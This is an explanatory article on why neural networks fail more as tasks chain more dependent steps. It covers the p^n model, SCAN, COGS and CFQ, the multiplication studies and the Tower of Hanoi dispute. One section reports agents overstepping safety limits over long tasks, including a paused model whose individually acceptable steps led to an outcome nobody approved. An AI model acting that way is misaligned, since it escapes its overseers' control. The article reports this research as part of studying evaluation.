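# Error compounding with compositional depth in neural networks

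## What is compositional depth, and why might errors grow with it?

Error compounding with compositional depth is the tendency of neural networks to fail more often as a task chains more dependent steps together, even when the network handles each step reliably on its own. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts on examples. For example, a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, may multiply any two one-digit numbers correctly but still get a long multiplication wrong. Researchers have studied the problem in small artificial languages, in mathematics and logic puzzles, and more recently in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software over many steps.

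A *primitive* is a single operation or behaviour that a network can learn and a tester can check in isolation. A *composition* combines primitives, in sequence or at the same time, into a larger task or situation. *Compositional depth* is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps between a problem's input and its answer.

### Depth, width and length in one multiplication

The usual way to make depth measurable is to draw the calculation as a computation graph. In the version that Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, use for language models, every value that appears during the calculation is a node, and lines run from each value to the values computed from it. Their primitives for long multiplication are one-digit multiplication, addition, taking the last digit of a number, carrying the other digit, and joining digits together. For 7 × 49 the graph looks like this,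 reading downwards:

```
layer 0      9     7     4
              \   / \   /
layer 1        63     28
              /  \   /  \
layer 2      6    3 2    8
              \  /   \  /
layer 3        63     28
                 \   /
layer 4           343
```

The first step is to compute the two products, 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28. The second step splits each product into a carried digit and a digit to write down, and the third joins the two digits again. (If a longer number replaced the 7, the next product would depend on the carried digit.) The fourth step adds 63 and 280, because the 28 stands in the tens column. The longest path from an input to the answer has four steps, so the depth is 4.

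That figure describes one method, and the problem may allow others. Adding up forty-nine sevens one at a time takes a chain of 48 additions, while recalling the answer takes a single step. When researchers assign a depth to a task, they choose an algorithm and a set of primitives, but the network may compute the answer differently.

Width is how many values a solver must hold at once. Dziri and colleagues derive it from the most common distance between a node and the inputs. In the example, the nodes at this distance form layer 2, which has four digits that must be held until their next use. They also calculate average parallelism by dividing the number of nodes by the depth, which here gives 12/4 = 3.

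Depth also differs from input length. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates input size from the number of operations that must be done in sequence. For example, inserting one item into a list of thirty is a long problem with one step. Even a count of operations can overstate depth. Adding a thousand numbers one after another takes a chain of 999 additions, but a solver who adds them in pairs, then adds the pair totals in pairs, and so on, needs only ten layers. Some problems seem to offer no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles, whose blanks can be filled independently, with one hard puzzle in which each blank depends on others. The total work may be equal, but extra processors speed up only the easy stack. The paper's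 argument rests on a widely held assumption of complexity theory, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time have no such shortcut.

### What a language model brings to such a graph

A network's success on a graph depends partly on its training data. The training distribution is the range of examples a network learns from and how often each kind appears; the test distribution is the equivalent for the examples researchers use to judge it. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of a gap between the two. Each problem can impose either, both or neither of two requirements. Training includes problems with only the first requirement and problems with only the second, but none with both. A network that still answers correctly when both are present shows *compositional generalisation*, which is correct behaviour on combinations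 that were absent from training but whose parts were present. Test designers try to keep the parts about equally common in training and test data while changing how they combine, a principle that *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) describes. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that one of the parts was unfamiliar.

Success also depends on how many steps the network can take. Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and process all of them in parallel through a fixed number of layers. One run from input to next token is called a *forward pass*. A forward pass has the same number of layers however hard the question is, which limits how deep a graph the model can work through before it has to produce a token.

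*Chain of thought* loosens that limit. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on looking up numbers in a list and adding them. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four such steps in one go, while R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, managed over 100.

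Text is sequential, though, so a model that writes out the graph must write one value at a time, each after the values it depends on. The four layers of 7 × 49 become a sequence of nine computed values, any of which can be wrong.

### The simplest model of compounding

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the answer is right only if every step is. The task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it fails nearly two times in three.

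| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0 | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula. Sinha and colleagues show that the success rate falls to *s* at a length of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). A 50% success rate over 1,000 steps requires a per-step accuracy *p* of about 0.9993, or seven errors in 10,000 steps.

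People draw opposite conclusions from this formula. Some conclude that errors pile up until long tasks are hopeless. Sinha and colleagues emphasize that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the manageable task ten times longer, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Both conclusions follow from the arithmetic. Which one matters in practice depends on how fast per-step accuracy improves and whether the formula describes real networks.

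The *n* in the formula counts every step that must succeed, including those outside the longest path, which determines the depth. At 99% accuracy per operation, all nine operations of 7 × 49 come out right 91% of the time; counting only the four on the longest path would give 96%. Errors therefore compound with width as well as depth, and Dziri and colleagues treat the cases separately, with one mathematical result for many independent uses of an operation side by side and another for an operation applied repeatedly to its own output. With depth, a wrong value also becomes the input of the next step, which may then be performed correctly on the wrong number.

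The formula relies on three assumptions, all of which researchers have since tested. The first is that errors are independent. If a model instead never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average accuracy on a first step is still 99%. But it completes about 57% of hundred-step tasks, rather than the 37% the formula predicts, because more of its errors fall in tasks that have already failed.

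The second assumption is a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual steps fell as their task went on, so long chains fail more often than the formula predicts. The third assumption is that mistakes are never corrected. A solver who checks the work, or who has a second route to the answer, can succeed more often than *p*ⁿ, and even a small chance of recovery at each step can keep the success rate from falling to zero.

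The formula seems to break down even with only two parts. If a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time, it should get both right 56% of the time. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested this multiplication rule by giving ten reasoning models 250 joined pairs of mathematics questions, each pair drawn from different subjects. All ten models deviated far from the rule. On a logarithmic scale, the total gap between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 69% to 237% of the predicted quantity. Some of that gap is probably noise, since eight attempts per question give only a coarse estimate of accuracy, but it is still large enough to make *p*ⁿ a baseline for comparison rather than a law.

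### New combinations and long repetitions

"Failing at composition" can mean two different things. A network may fail on a combination that was not in its training data, even one with only two parts, or it may fail at an operation it has learned well because the task requires repeating it a hundred times.

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduced separate tests for two abilities that linguists and philosophers had named long before language models. *Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". *Productivity* is the ability to handle sequences longer than any seen in training.

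A model can fail even at shallow depth when a problem combines skills in a new way. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents matched sets of training and test problems in mathematics. Some test problems required the same skill as the training problems at greater difficulty, such as counting rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Others required combining two skills trained separately, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after training on common divisors of integers and on roots of polynomials. Further training of Qwen models led to notable gains on the harder problems but only limited gains on those that combined skills.

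Models can fail from repetition alone, even when there is nothing new to combine. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy followed *p*ⁿ, the model would be right on at most about 95.5% of individual turns, which does not fit its near-perfect accuracy on the first.

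The formula helps distinguish compounding errors from a failure to combine operations. If a network performs each of two operations with 99% accuracy, and the task only requires doing one after the other, it should succeed about 98% of the time. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, compounding cannot be the reason, and the problem must lie in the combination itself. A slow decline in accuracy over hundreds of identical steps suggests compounding.

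In practice these cases overlap, because a chain longer than any in the training data is itself new and long tasks rarely repeat a single operation. He and colleagues separate these factors by comparing chains of a single skill, chains that switch between skills, and graphs whose branches split and later merge. At a merge, the model has to retrieve and combine results it produced some time ago, which it never has to do when it practises one skill at a time. In their experiments, models scored near the maximum on the single operations of a branching task, but their performance fell sharply when the task needed the whole graph. In their mathematical analysis, they also state that, without further assumptions, perfect accuracy on single skills cannot rule out failure on tasks that combine them.

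### Short tests and long use

The same gap appears in safety testing. A *safety property* is a statement that a system never does a specified unacceptable thing in any situation within a stated range, so a single violation breaks it. If an agent oversteps once in 10,000 opportunities on average, and violations are independent, 300 one-off tests would most likely (97%) find nothing, but the chance of at least one violation over 10,000 opportunities in use is about 63%. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a bound of this form holds even when violations are not independent, provided that the risk at each opportunity never drops below some fixed level before the first violation.

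Much testing examines behaviours one at a time or in short episodes. *Risky-Bench* (2026) criticises existing agent evaluations for judging behaviour in isolation rather than during realistic long tasks. *TRACE* (2026) describes a shift from scoring single outputs to scoring whole sequences of actions. Length seems to matter. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), the share of unsafe outcomes rose from 43.3% to 49.4% when the same 180 adversarial scenarios could run for up to ten turns instead of four, though the sample deliberately included extra cases of long-horizon risk.

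When people use a model, it combines behaviours and carries them on for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways that existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI writes that in one incident, each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

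## Can a network that has learned the parts handle new combinations of them?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, as devices that learn associations, could not account for systematicity. As an example of systematicity, they pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) reports that Hadley reviewed the networks of the time in 1994 and found none as systematic as people.

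### SCAN: translating commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment. Their benchmark, SCAN, is a miniature language of 13 words. Each of its 20,910 commands translates into exactly one sequence of actions, drawn from a set of six. For example:

```
jump                    JUMP
jump left               LTURN JUMP
jump thrice             JUMP JUMP JUMP
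jump opposite left      LTURN LTURN JUMP
look after run twice    RUN RUN LOOK
```

They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, store it as a list of numbers, and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 versions on each test.

How well the networks generalised depended on which commands the researchers withheld from training. When they withheld a random 20%, the best network translated 99.8% of the unseen commands correctly, and a network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% right. Even these early networks could therefore handle some new combinations. But a random split leaves commands similar to the test commands in the training set. For example, a network tested on "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" had already been trained on each half dozens of times in other commands.

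Longer commands were much harder. When networks were trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on sequences of 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. Some networks stopped too early, and when Lake and Baroni forced the best one to produce the right number of actions, its score rose to 60.2%. Even then, accuracy fell from about 96% on 24-action commands to 23% on 48-action commands. If the error rate per action had stayed constant, accuracy would have fallen only to about 92%, so compounding at a constant rate explains very little of the drop.

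In the best-known split, the networks trained on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, but on "jump" only by itself. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump left", and the best network got 1.2% right. Length cannot explain the failure, because the networks had mastered equally long commands with the other verbs.

When Lake and Baroni withheld "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored 90.3%. They attribute the difference to the outputs, since the left-turn action appears in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jump action appeared only with the bare word. In the network's internal representations, "run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" was not close to any other command, so the network had no basis for treating it as another verb. Accuracy rose gradually as they added composed examples of "jump"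 to the training data, reaching 38.3% with 8 examples and 88.4% with 32.

A learner who only ever meets "jump" alone may reasonably conclude that it does not combine with anything. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, therefore tested words that the network knew well. They withheld every command that applied "around right" to a verb, but left in "around left" and many other uses of "right". Accuracy on the withheld commands was 2.46%. When they withheld only "jump around right" and left in "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", accuracy was 98.43%. Even examples with a single verb were enough for the network to extend the phrase to "jump" almost perfectly. The network could swap one verb for another inside a phrase it had seen, but it could not build the phrase from "around" and "right".

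Dessì and Baroni got better results with a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together instead of reading them one by one. It scored 69.2% on the "jump" split and 56.7% on "around right", as *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (Baroni, 2019) describes. Its errors did not fit the researchers' first guess, that it had learned some of the rules (say, the one for "twice") and missed others. It carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but failed on "jump left after run", and it managed "run around right" but failed on "walk around right". A correct answer on one combination was thus poor evidence that the network could handle a very similar one, which makes it hard to test a sample of combinations and infer the rest.

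### COGS: new words in old structures, and new structures

SCAN covers only a sliver of English grammar. Kim and Linzen built COGS to test a wider range of constructions. The network reads an English sentence and translates it into a logical form, a notation that spells out who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes:

```
cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1)
```

Here x1 is a cat, x2 is an event of smiling, and x1 is the one who smiles. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero.

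COGS has 21 kinds of test case, with 1,000 sentences each. Most of them require *lexical generalisation*, which means interpreting a known word in a known structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in the training sentences ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in the test sentences ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Three cases require *structural generalisation*, in which the sentence structure itself is new. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and only as subjects in the test. The other two concern nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Training sentences have at most 2 levels of nesting, and test sentences have 3 to 12.

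In 2020, transformers and two kinds of recurrent network scored 96–99% on new sentences of the same kinds as in training. They averaged between 16% and 35% across the 21 generalisation cases, and scored at or near zero on the structural ones. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. People also find deep nesting hard, but they can follow three to five levels, where the networks failed almost completely.

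An average over the 21 cases hides the structural failures, because 18 of the cases are lexical and a system that got only those right would score 86%. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists the scores of later systems. In 2021, for instance, Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's overall score from 35% to 81%, mainly by training it for longer and changing how it encoded word positions. The improved transformer scored 95% on the lexical cases and 0% on each of the structural ones.

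*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) replaced hand-picked gaps with a general measure of how new a test's combinations are. Its dataset, CFQ, pairs 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, people and companies, with database queries. A program generates each question from a fixed set of rules, so the researchers know which rules (*atoms*) and which combinations of rules (*compounds*) went into it. If compound *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the compounds in training and *q*ₖ of those in the test, the compound divergence is 1 − Σ *p*ₖ^0.1 *q*ₖ^0.9. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when training and test have no compound in common. The researchers made the divergence as large as they could, about 0.7, while keeping the atoms almost equally common in training and test. Three types of network that had scored 97–99% on random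 splits averaged 15–19% on these high-divergence splits.

### How much of this was the format?

Both SCAN and COGS drew the objection that their scores partly reflect how the answers are written. For SCAN, the worry was that a network might score well without composing anything. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) tested some networks that had to choose each action without seeing their previous output. These networks still scored 100% on the random split, because SCAN commands can be translated almost word by word. When the task was reversed, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, their scores fell to between 51% and 61%, while networks that could see their previous output stayed above 99%. The objection applied less to SCAN's low scores. More careful training raised the best score on the "jump" test only to 12.5%, and no network scored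 above 0.3% on the reversed version of that test.

The format of COGS, by contrast, made networks look worse than they were. Wu and colleagues changed details of the logical forms and training sentences that did not affect the sentences' meaning. Each variable in COGS consists of three separate symbols, "x", "_" and a number. Deleting the first two raised a transformer's accuracy on one lexical case from 62% to 81%.

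A more deeply nested sentence is also longer, so its logical form contains position numbers that did not appear in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, which supplied the missing numbers without adding deeper nesting. Their networks then beat the best published results on both nesting cases by a wide margin. Kim and Linzen had thought unfamiliar numbers were a minor factor, because only 0.5% of the nesting errors had the right structure with the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network had stopped too early. However, a network that has never produced a long answer would also be likely to stop early.

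Failures on subjects such as "the cake on the plate" were harder to fix. During training, such phrases occur only in objects, so they always have high position numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of the sentence and inserted the filler word "um" in places, so that the phrases also appeared at low positions. This raised a transformer's accuracy from 0% to 20.5%. In their corrected benchmark, ReCOGS, which also gives variables random numbers, transformers averaged 4.5% on this case and recurrent networks 13.4%. The format therefore seems to account for most of the trouble with nesting but only part of the trouble with modified subjects.

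The test may also be unfair. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a learner who sees "on the plate" only in objects could conclude that English does not allow it in subjects. Jabbar and colleagues (2025) argued that the case is not a well-posed test at all. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reply that people readily understand subjects whose structure they have never met, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a network. I think their argument is the stronger one if the goal is human-like generalisation, but their experiment on what the training data lacked is more useful.

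### Variety in the training data

Wu and colleagues had improved results further by adding phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects in the training sentences. They attributed the improvement to the wider range of word positions. Moisio and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the phrases to subjects only, which supplies the missing positions just as well. Accuracy on modified subjects dropped from 32.0% to 0.2%, so the wider range of positions could not be the main reason for the improvement.

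Their own explanation is that a network needs evidence that noun phrases are interchangeable. If "a cat", "a big cat" and "a cat chasing a mouse" all appear as both subjects and objects, then "a cat on a mat" can probably be either one too. They call the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type its *type diversity*, and they increased it step by step. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it, and no training set contained the structure being tested.

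| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "eating a bone", in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4% |

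The first row matters because it rules out sheer quantity: 60% more sentences of the old kinds made no difference. Verb tenses add no variety to noun phrases, and their small gain is within the noise. (The noise is considerable. With relative clauses added, the standard deviation between training runs was 18 percentage points.)

Moisio and colleagues then built 120 variants of SCAN, varying the number of verbs and the number of structures separately. Accuracy on both new verbs and new structures was around 0–3% with little variety and reached 60–90% with enough. This suggests that structural generalisation looked so much harder in COGS because the training data had about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase. The result also complicates the lesson of CFQ, since accuracy in these experiments rose with compound divergence. This happened because the test stayed fixed while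 the training data grew more varied. A large divergence can therefore mean either that the test is further from the training data or that the training data are more varied than the test.

Variety has not helped with every structure. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes SLOG, a successor to COGS that adds 17 structural categories. Moisio and colleagues raised a small transformer's average score on most of these from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly by using more varied noun phrases, but its score on relative clauses in subjects stayed at 1.8%.

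### What scale adds

In earlier work, larger models did not always handle new combinations better. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger pretrained models, after further training on the task, generally did no better than smaller ones on new combinations, or did worse. Performance improved with size when models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller models trained on the task still beat them.

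In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found conditions under which scaling does work. They created each task by choosing a few modules from a larger set and blending them into one small network. A second network had to predict the small network's outputs. This second network was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. With *M* modules and *K* of them per task, the number of possible tasks grows roughly as *M*ᴷ, so as *M* and *K* increase, a training set soon cannot cover them all.

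The network learned to predict outputs for combinations it had never seen as its size and the number of training tasks increased. With 16 modules and three per task, its predictions accounted for 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held whether it received the task description in words, as examples or in a scrambled code. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

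A proof in the paper helps explain why. For a given precision, a network that exploits the shared structure needs a number of neurons proportional to *M*, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially many. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

The training data must also meet two conditions: every module has to appear somewhere, and no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the others. SCAN's "jump" split breaks something like the second condition, since "jump" never appears with any other word. The "around right" split does not obviously break it, because "around" and "right" both combine with many other words. The problem there may again be a lack of variety. SCAN has only two directions, which gives a network little basis for treating "left" and "right" as members of a class.

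In the main experiments, the modules combine side by side in a single step, so success there is weak evidence that a network can handle chains in which each result feeds the next.

Results on images are similar. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and diversity of data separately and found that diversity drove generalisation to new combinations. Two widely used pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance but were imperfect.

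### Teaching a network to compose

In 2018, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to compose by practising in many environments with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Meta-learning means training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Their transformer trained on a series of miniature languages in which the same words had different meanings. Memorising the meanings didn't help, so the network had to work them out from a few examples and apply them in new combinations.

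The trained network performed about as well as people on a comparable task with made-up words, and it made errors on fewer than 1% of commands in SCAN's "jump" and "around right" splits. Yet it got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the structural cases in COGS. It had learned from practice to use new words in familiar patterns (lexical generalisation), but not to handle longer or unfamiliar structures.

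Another approach is to prompt a large language model. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues used 14 examples in the prompt to show OpenAI's code-davinci-002 how to break a SCAN command into shorter commands, translate the shortest first, and reuse each translation in the next. The model solved at least 99% of commands in every split, including the length split. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it solved only 16%. The method turns one deep problem into several shallow ones, but the people who wrote the prompt supplied the decomposition.

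### When the model may have seen the test

Such scores do not settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. The "jump" split is informative only because the experimenters know that the network's training data never combines "jump" with other words. When a language model is trained on a large part of the web, its training data includes many instances of "jump twice" and may include SCAN itself, which Lake and Baroni put online in 2018.

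New test sentences do not remove the problem, because the model's training data may still contain their structure. Moisio and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Jabbar and colleagues tested pretrained language models on the COGS case with modified subjects. The models handled it easily, but their training data included ordinary English, in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" are common as subjects, so the test no longer measured structural generalization.

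Exposure to the structure does not guarantee success, either. Wu and colleagues list scores of 0% on the same case for two older pretrained models, BART and T5. Both had also been trained on a great deal of English, but the task required them to express its meaning in an unfamiliar notation.

Researchers know which combinations are new to a network only if they train it from scratch, so the clearest evidence comes from those networks. They sometimes handle new combinations, provided that the training data are varied and well connected. When a task requires a combination that nobody has written down, it matters whether a pretrained model can compose the answer or relies on having seen something similar, and a high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will do. On other tasks, the difference may not matter to someone who only needs the right answer.

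## How far does language model accuracy fall as problems get deeper?

Researchers measure the effect of depth by keeping the operations the same and making a model carry out more of them. Dziri and colleagues did this in 2023 with three kinds of problem. The first was multiplication of increasingly long numbers. The second was a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and with which pet, and the researchers made it harder by adding houses and attributes. The third was a dynamic programming problem, which is solved by combining solutions to smaller problems. Given a list of whole numbers, the model had to pick the ones with the largest total without picking any two that were next to each other in the list.

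On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%.

### Practice inside and outside the trained range

Those models might have done poorly because they had too little training on such problems, so Dziri and colleagues trained an older model, GPT-3, further on about 1.8 million multiplications. Each needed at most nine one-digit products, a limit that allows three-digit by three-digit problems but not four-digit by three-digit ones. The researchers also trained other copies of GPT-3 on 142,000 dynamic programming problems and 41,000 puzzles.

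The trained models were nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes they had trained on, but accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. A model trained on worked solutions showing every intermediate step was also nearly perfect inside the trained range and failed completely outside it. The researchers also kept two multiplication runs going long after the models had fitted their training data, because some networks start to generalise only at that stage, an effect called *grokking*. The runs cost $90,000 and did not improve accuracy on larger problems.

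### Three kinds of error

When a model writes out its working, a program can compare each intermediate value with the correct one. In the 7 × 49 example, suppose the model writes 7 × 9 = 62. Dziri and colleagues call this a *local error*, meaning that the inputs are correct but the operation is done wrong. If the model then adds 62 and 280 to get 342, the addition is correct but one of its inputs is wrong, so the answer is a *propagation error*. If it instead writes 343, they call this a *restoration error*, because the answer is right even though 62 + 280 is not 343.

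Almost every value in the first layers of the graph was fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers conclude that the models could perform single steps but could not compose them. The error count is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because one early mistake turns every value that depends on it into a propagation error, so a careful solver who made one mistake near the start would produce the same pattern.

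Restoration errors are more revealing because they show that the written steps did not produce the answer. In one experiment, the training data contained no four-digit by two-digit multiplications, and 82.3% of the correct answers to such problems came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect the model had memorised answers, since the web probably contains many more finished multiplications than worked ones. The model may also have computed parts of the answer internally while writing out steps it did not use. In either case, scoring only the final answers overstated how well the model followed the procedure.

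Some parts of an answer can be found without most of the procedure. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The models learned both patterns, which explains why their wrong answers were often partly right.

Dziri and colleagues propose that the models were doing something similar on a larger scale, which they call *linearized subgraph matching*. On this account, a model recognises pieces of calculation from its training data and strings them together instead of learning the algorithm. To test this, they counted how often each value in a model's working, together with everything that fed into it, appeared in the training data. Such matches were significantly more common in problems the model got right than in those it got wrong. This fits the hypothesis and also explains why performance fell at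 the edge of the trained range, where long matching pieces run out. The evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers had no access to the models' internal activity. They also argued mathematically that small errors must accumulate in any such model, which is a separate explanation for the same curves.

### Two grade-school problems in a row

A chain of two problems is the shortest test of depth and has a clear baseline. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) paired problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, so that the answer to the first became a number, X, in the second. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and the second asks for the size of a locker, given that a smaller one measures X cubic inches.

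By the multiplication rule, a model's accuracy on the pairs should equal its accuracy on the first problems times its accuracy on the second problems with X filled in. Most models scored lower than this. The shortfall was 2 to 12 times larger for the cheaper model in a family than for the expensive one, even when the two scored about the same on single problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised for mathematics, solved over 80% of a set of competition problems but under 60% of the grade-school pairs.

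Hosseini and colleagues looked for the cause. The models had probably not memorised the test, because they did about as well when a number in a problem was changed. The second question distracted some models, which then missed details in the first, such as the word "each". Models answered the second question about as well after an unrelated question as they did on its own. They did worse when it used the first answer, even if they had got that answer right. The chance of an error on the second step therefore depended on its place in the chain, so multiplying the two accuracies gave too high an estimate even with only two steps.

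Training on GSM8K solutions could widen the gap. Gemma 2 27B's scores on single problems and on pairs both rose at first, but after 100 training steps the score on pairs fell while the score on single problems kept rising.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models much more help in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5.4 break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate questions, then tested six models on each question separately and on the whole problem. The models tried the whole problem without help, with a list of the steps, and with both the steps and their answers. For 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every intermediate question in at least one of eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given all the intermediate answers. The range fell to 24–37% after the researchers removed problems with suspected grading errors.

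These percentages do not describe mathematics problems in general, because the researchers chose problems that a small Qwen model had failed although it could solve their parts. All six models have downloadable weights and were well behind the best of 2026. The researchers never separately tested the last step, which joins the intermediate results, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. Some of these failures may therefore come from one hard final step. These failures are not error compounding in the ordinary sense, since the model received correct values for all the earlier steps.

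Choosing which steps to take was a separate difficulty. Of 38 problems from the AIME mathematics competition that the small model Qwen3-8B had failed, it solved 17 when given a correct list of steps and 5 when given a list written for a different problem.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025 the leading AI companies had released reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of them on four puzzles that can be made harder by adding one piece at a time. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

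In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the solver makes two rows of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

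| Puzzle | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, *N* disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, *N* of each colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, *N* pairs | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World, *N* blocks | roughly proportional to *N* | by 30 blocks |

Reasoning models stayed accurate on deeper problems than ordinary models did, but the accuracy of both eventually fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of fundamental barriers to general reasoning, and newspapers reported the findings widely.

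The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and was written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It made three main objections. The first was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so the models had received zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. The second was that long Hanoi solutions approach the limit on a model's output, and that models sometimes stop early and state that the pattern continues. The third was that the models could produce a general solution to the puzzle. When asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk version, several of them nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

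The first objection was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version. They pointed out that models had already failed on puzzles with three pairs, which are solvable.

The token limit does not explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, an 8-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. In a corrected version of the comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that models misjudge how much they can write. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, and the models' lists contained wrong moves. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

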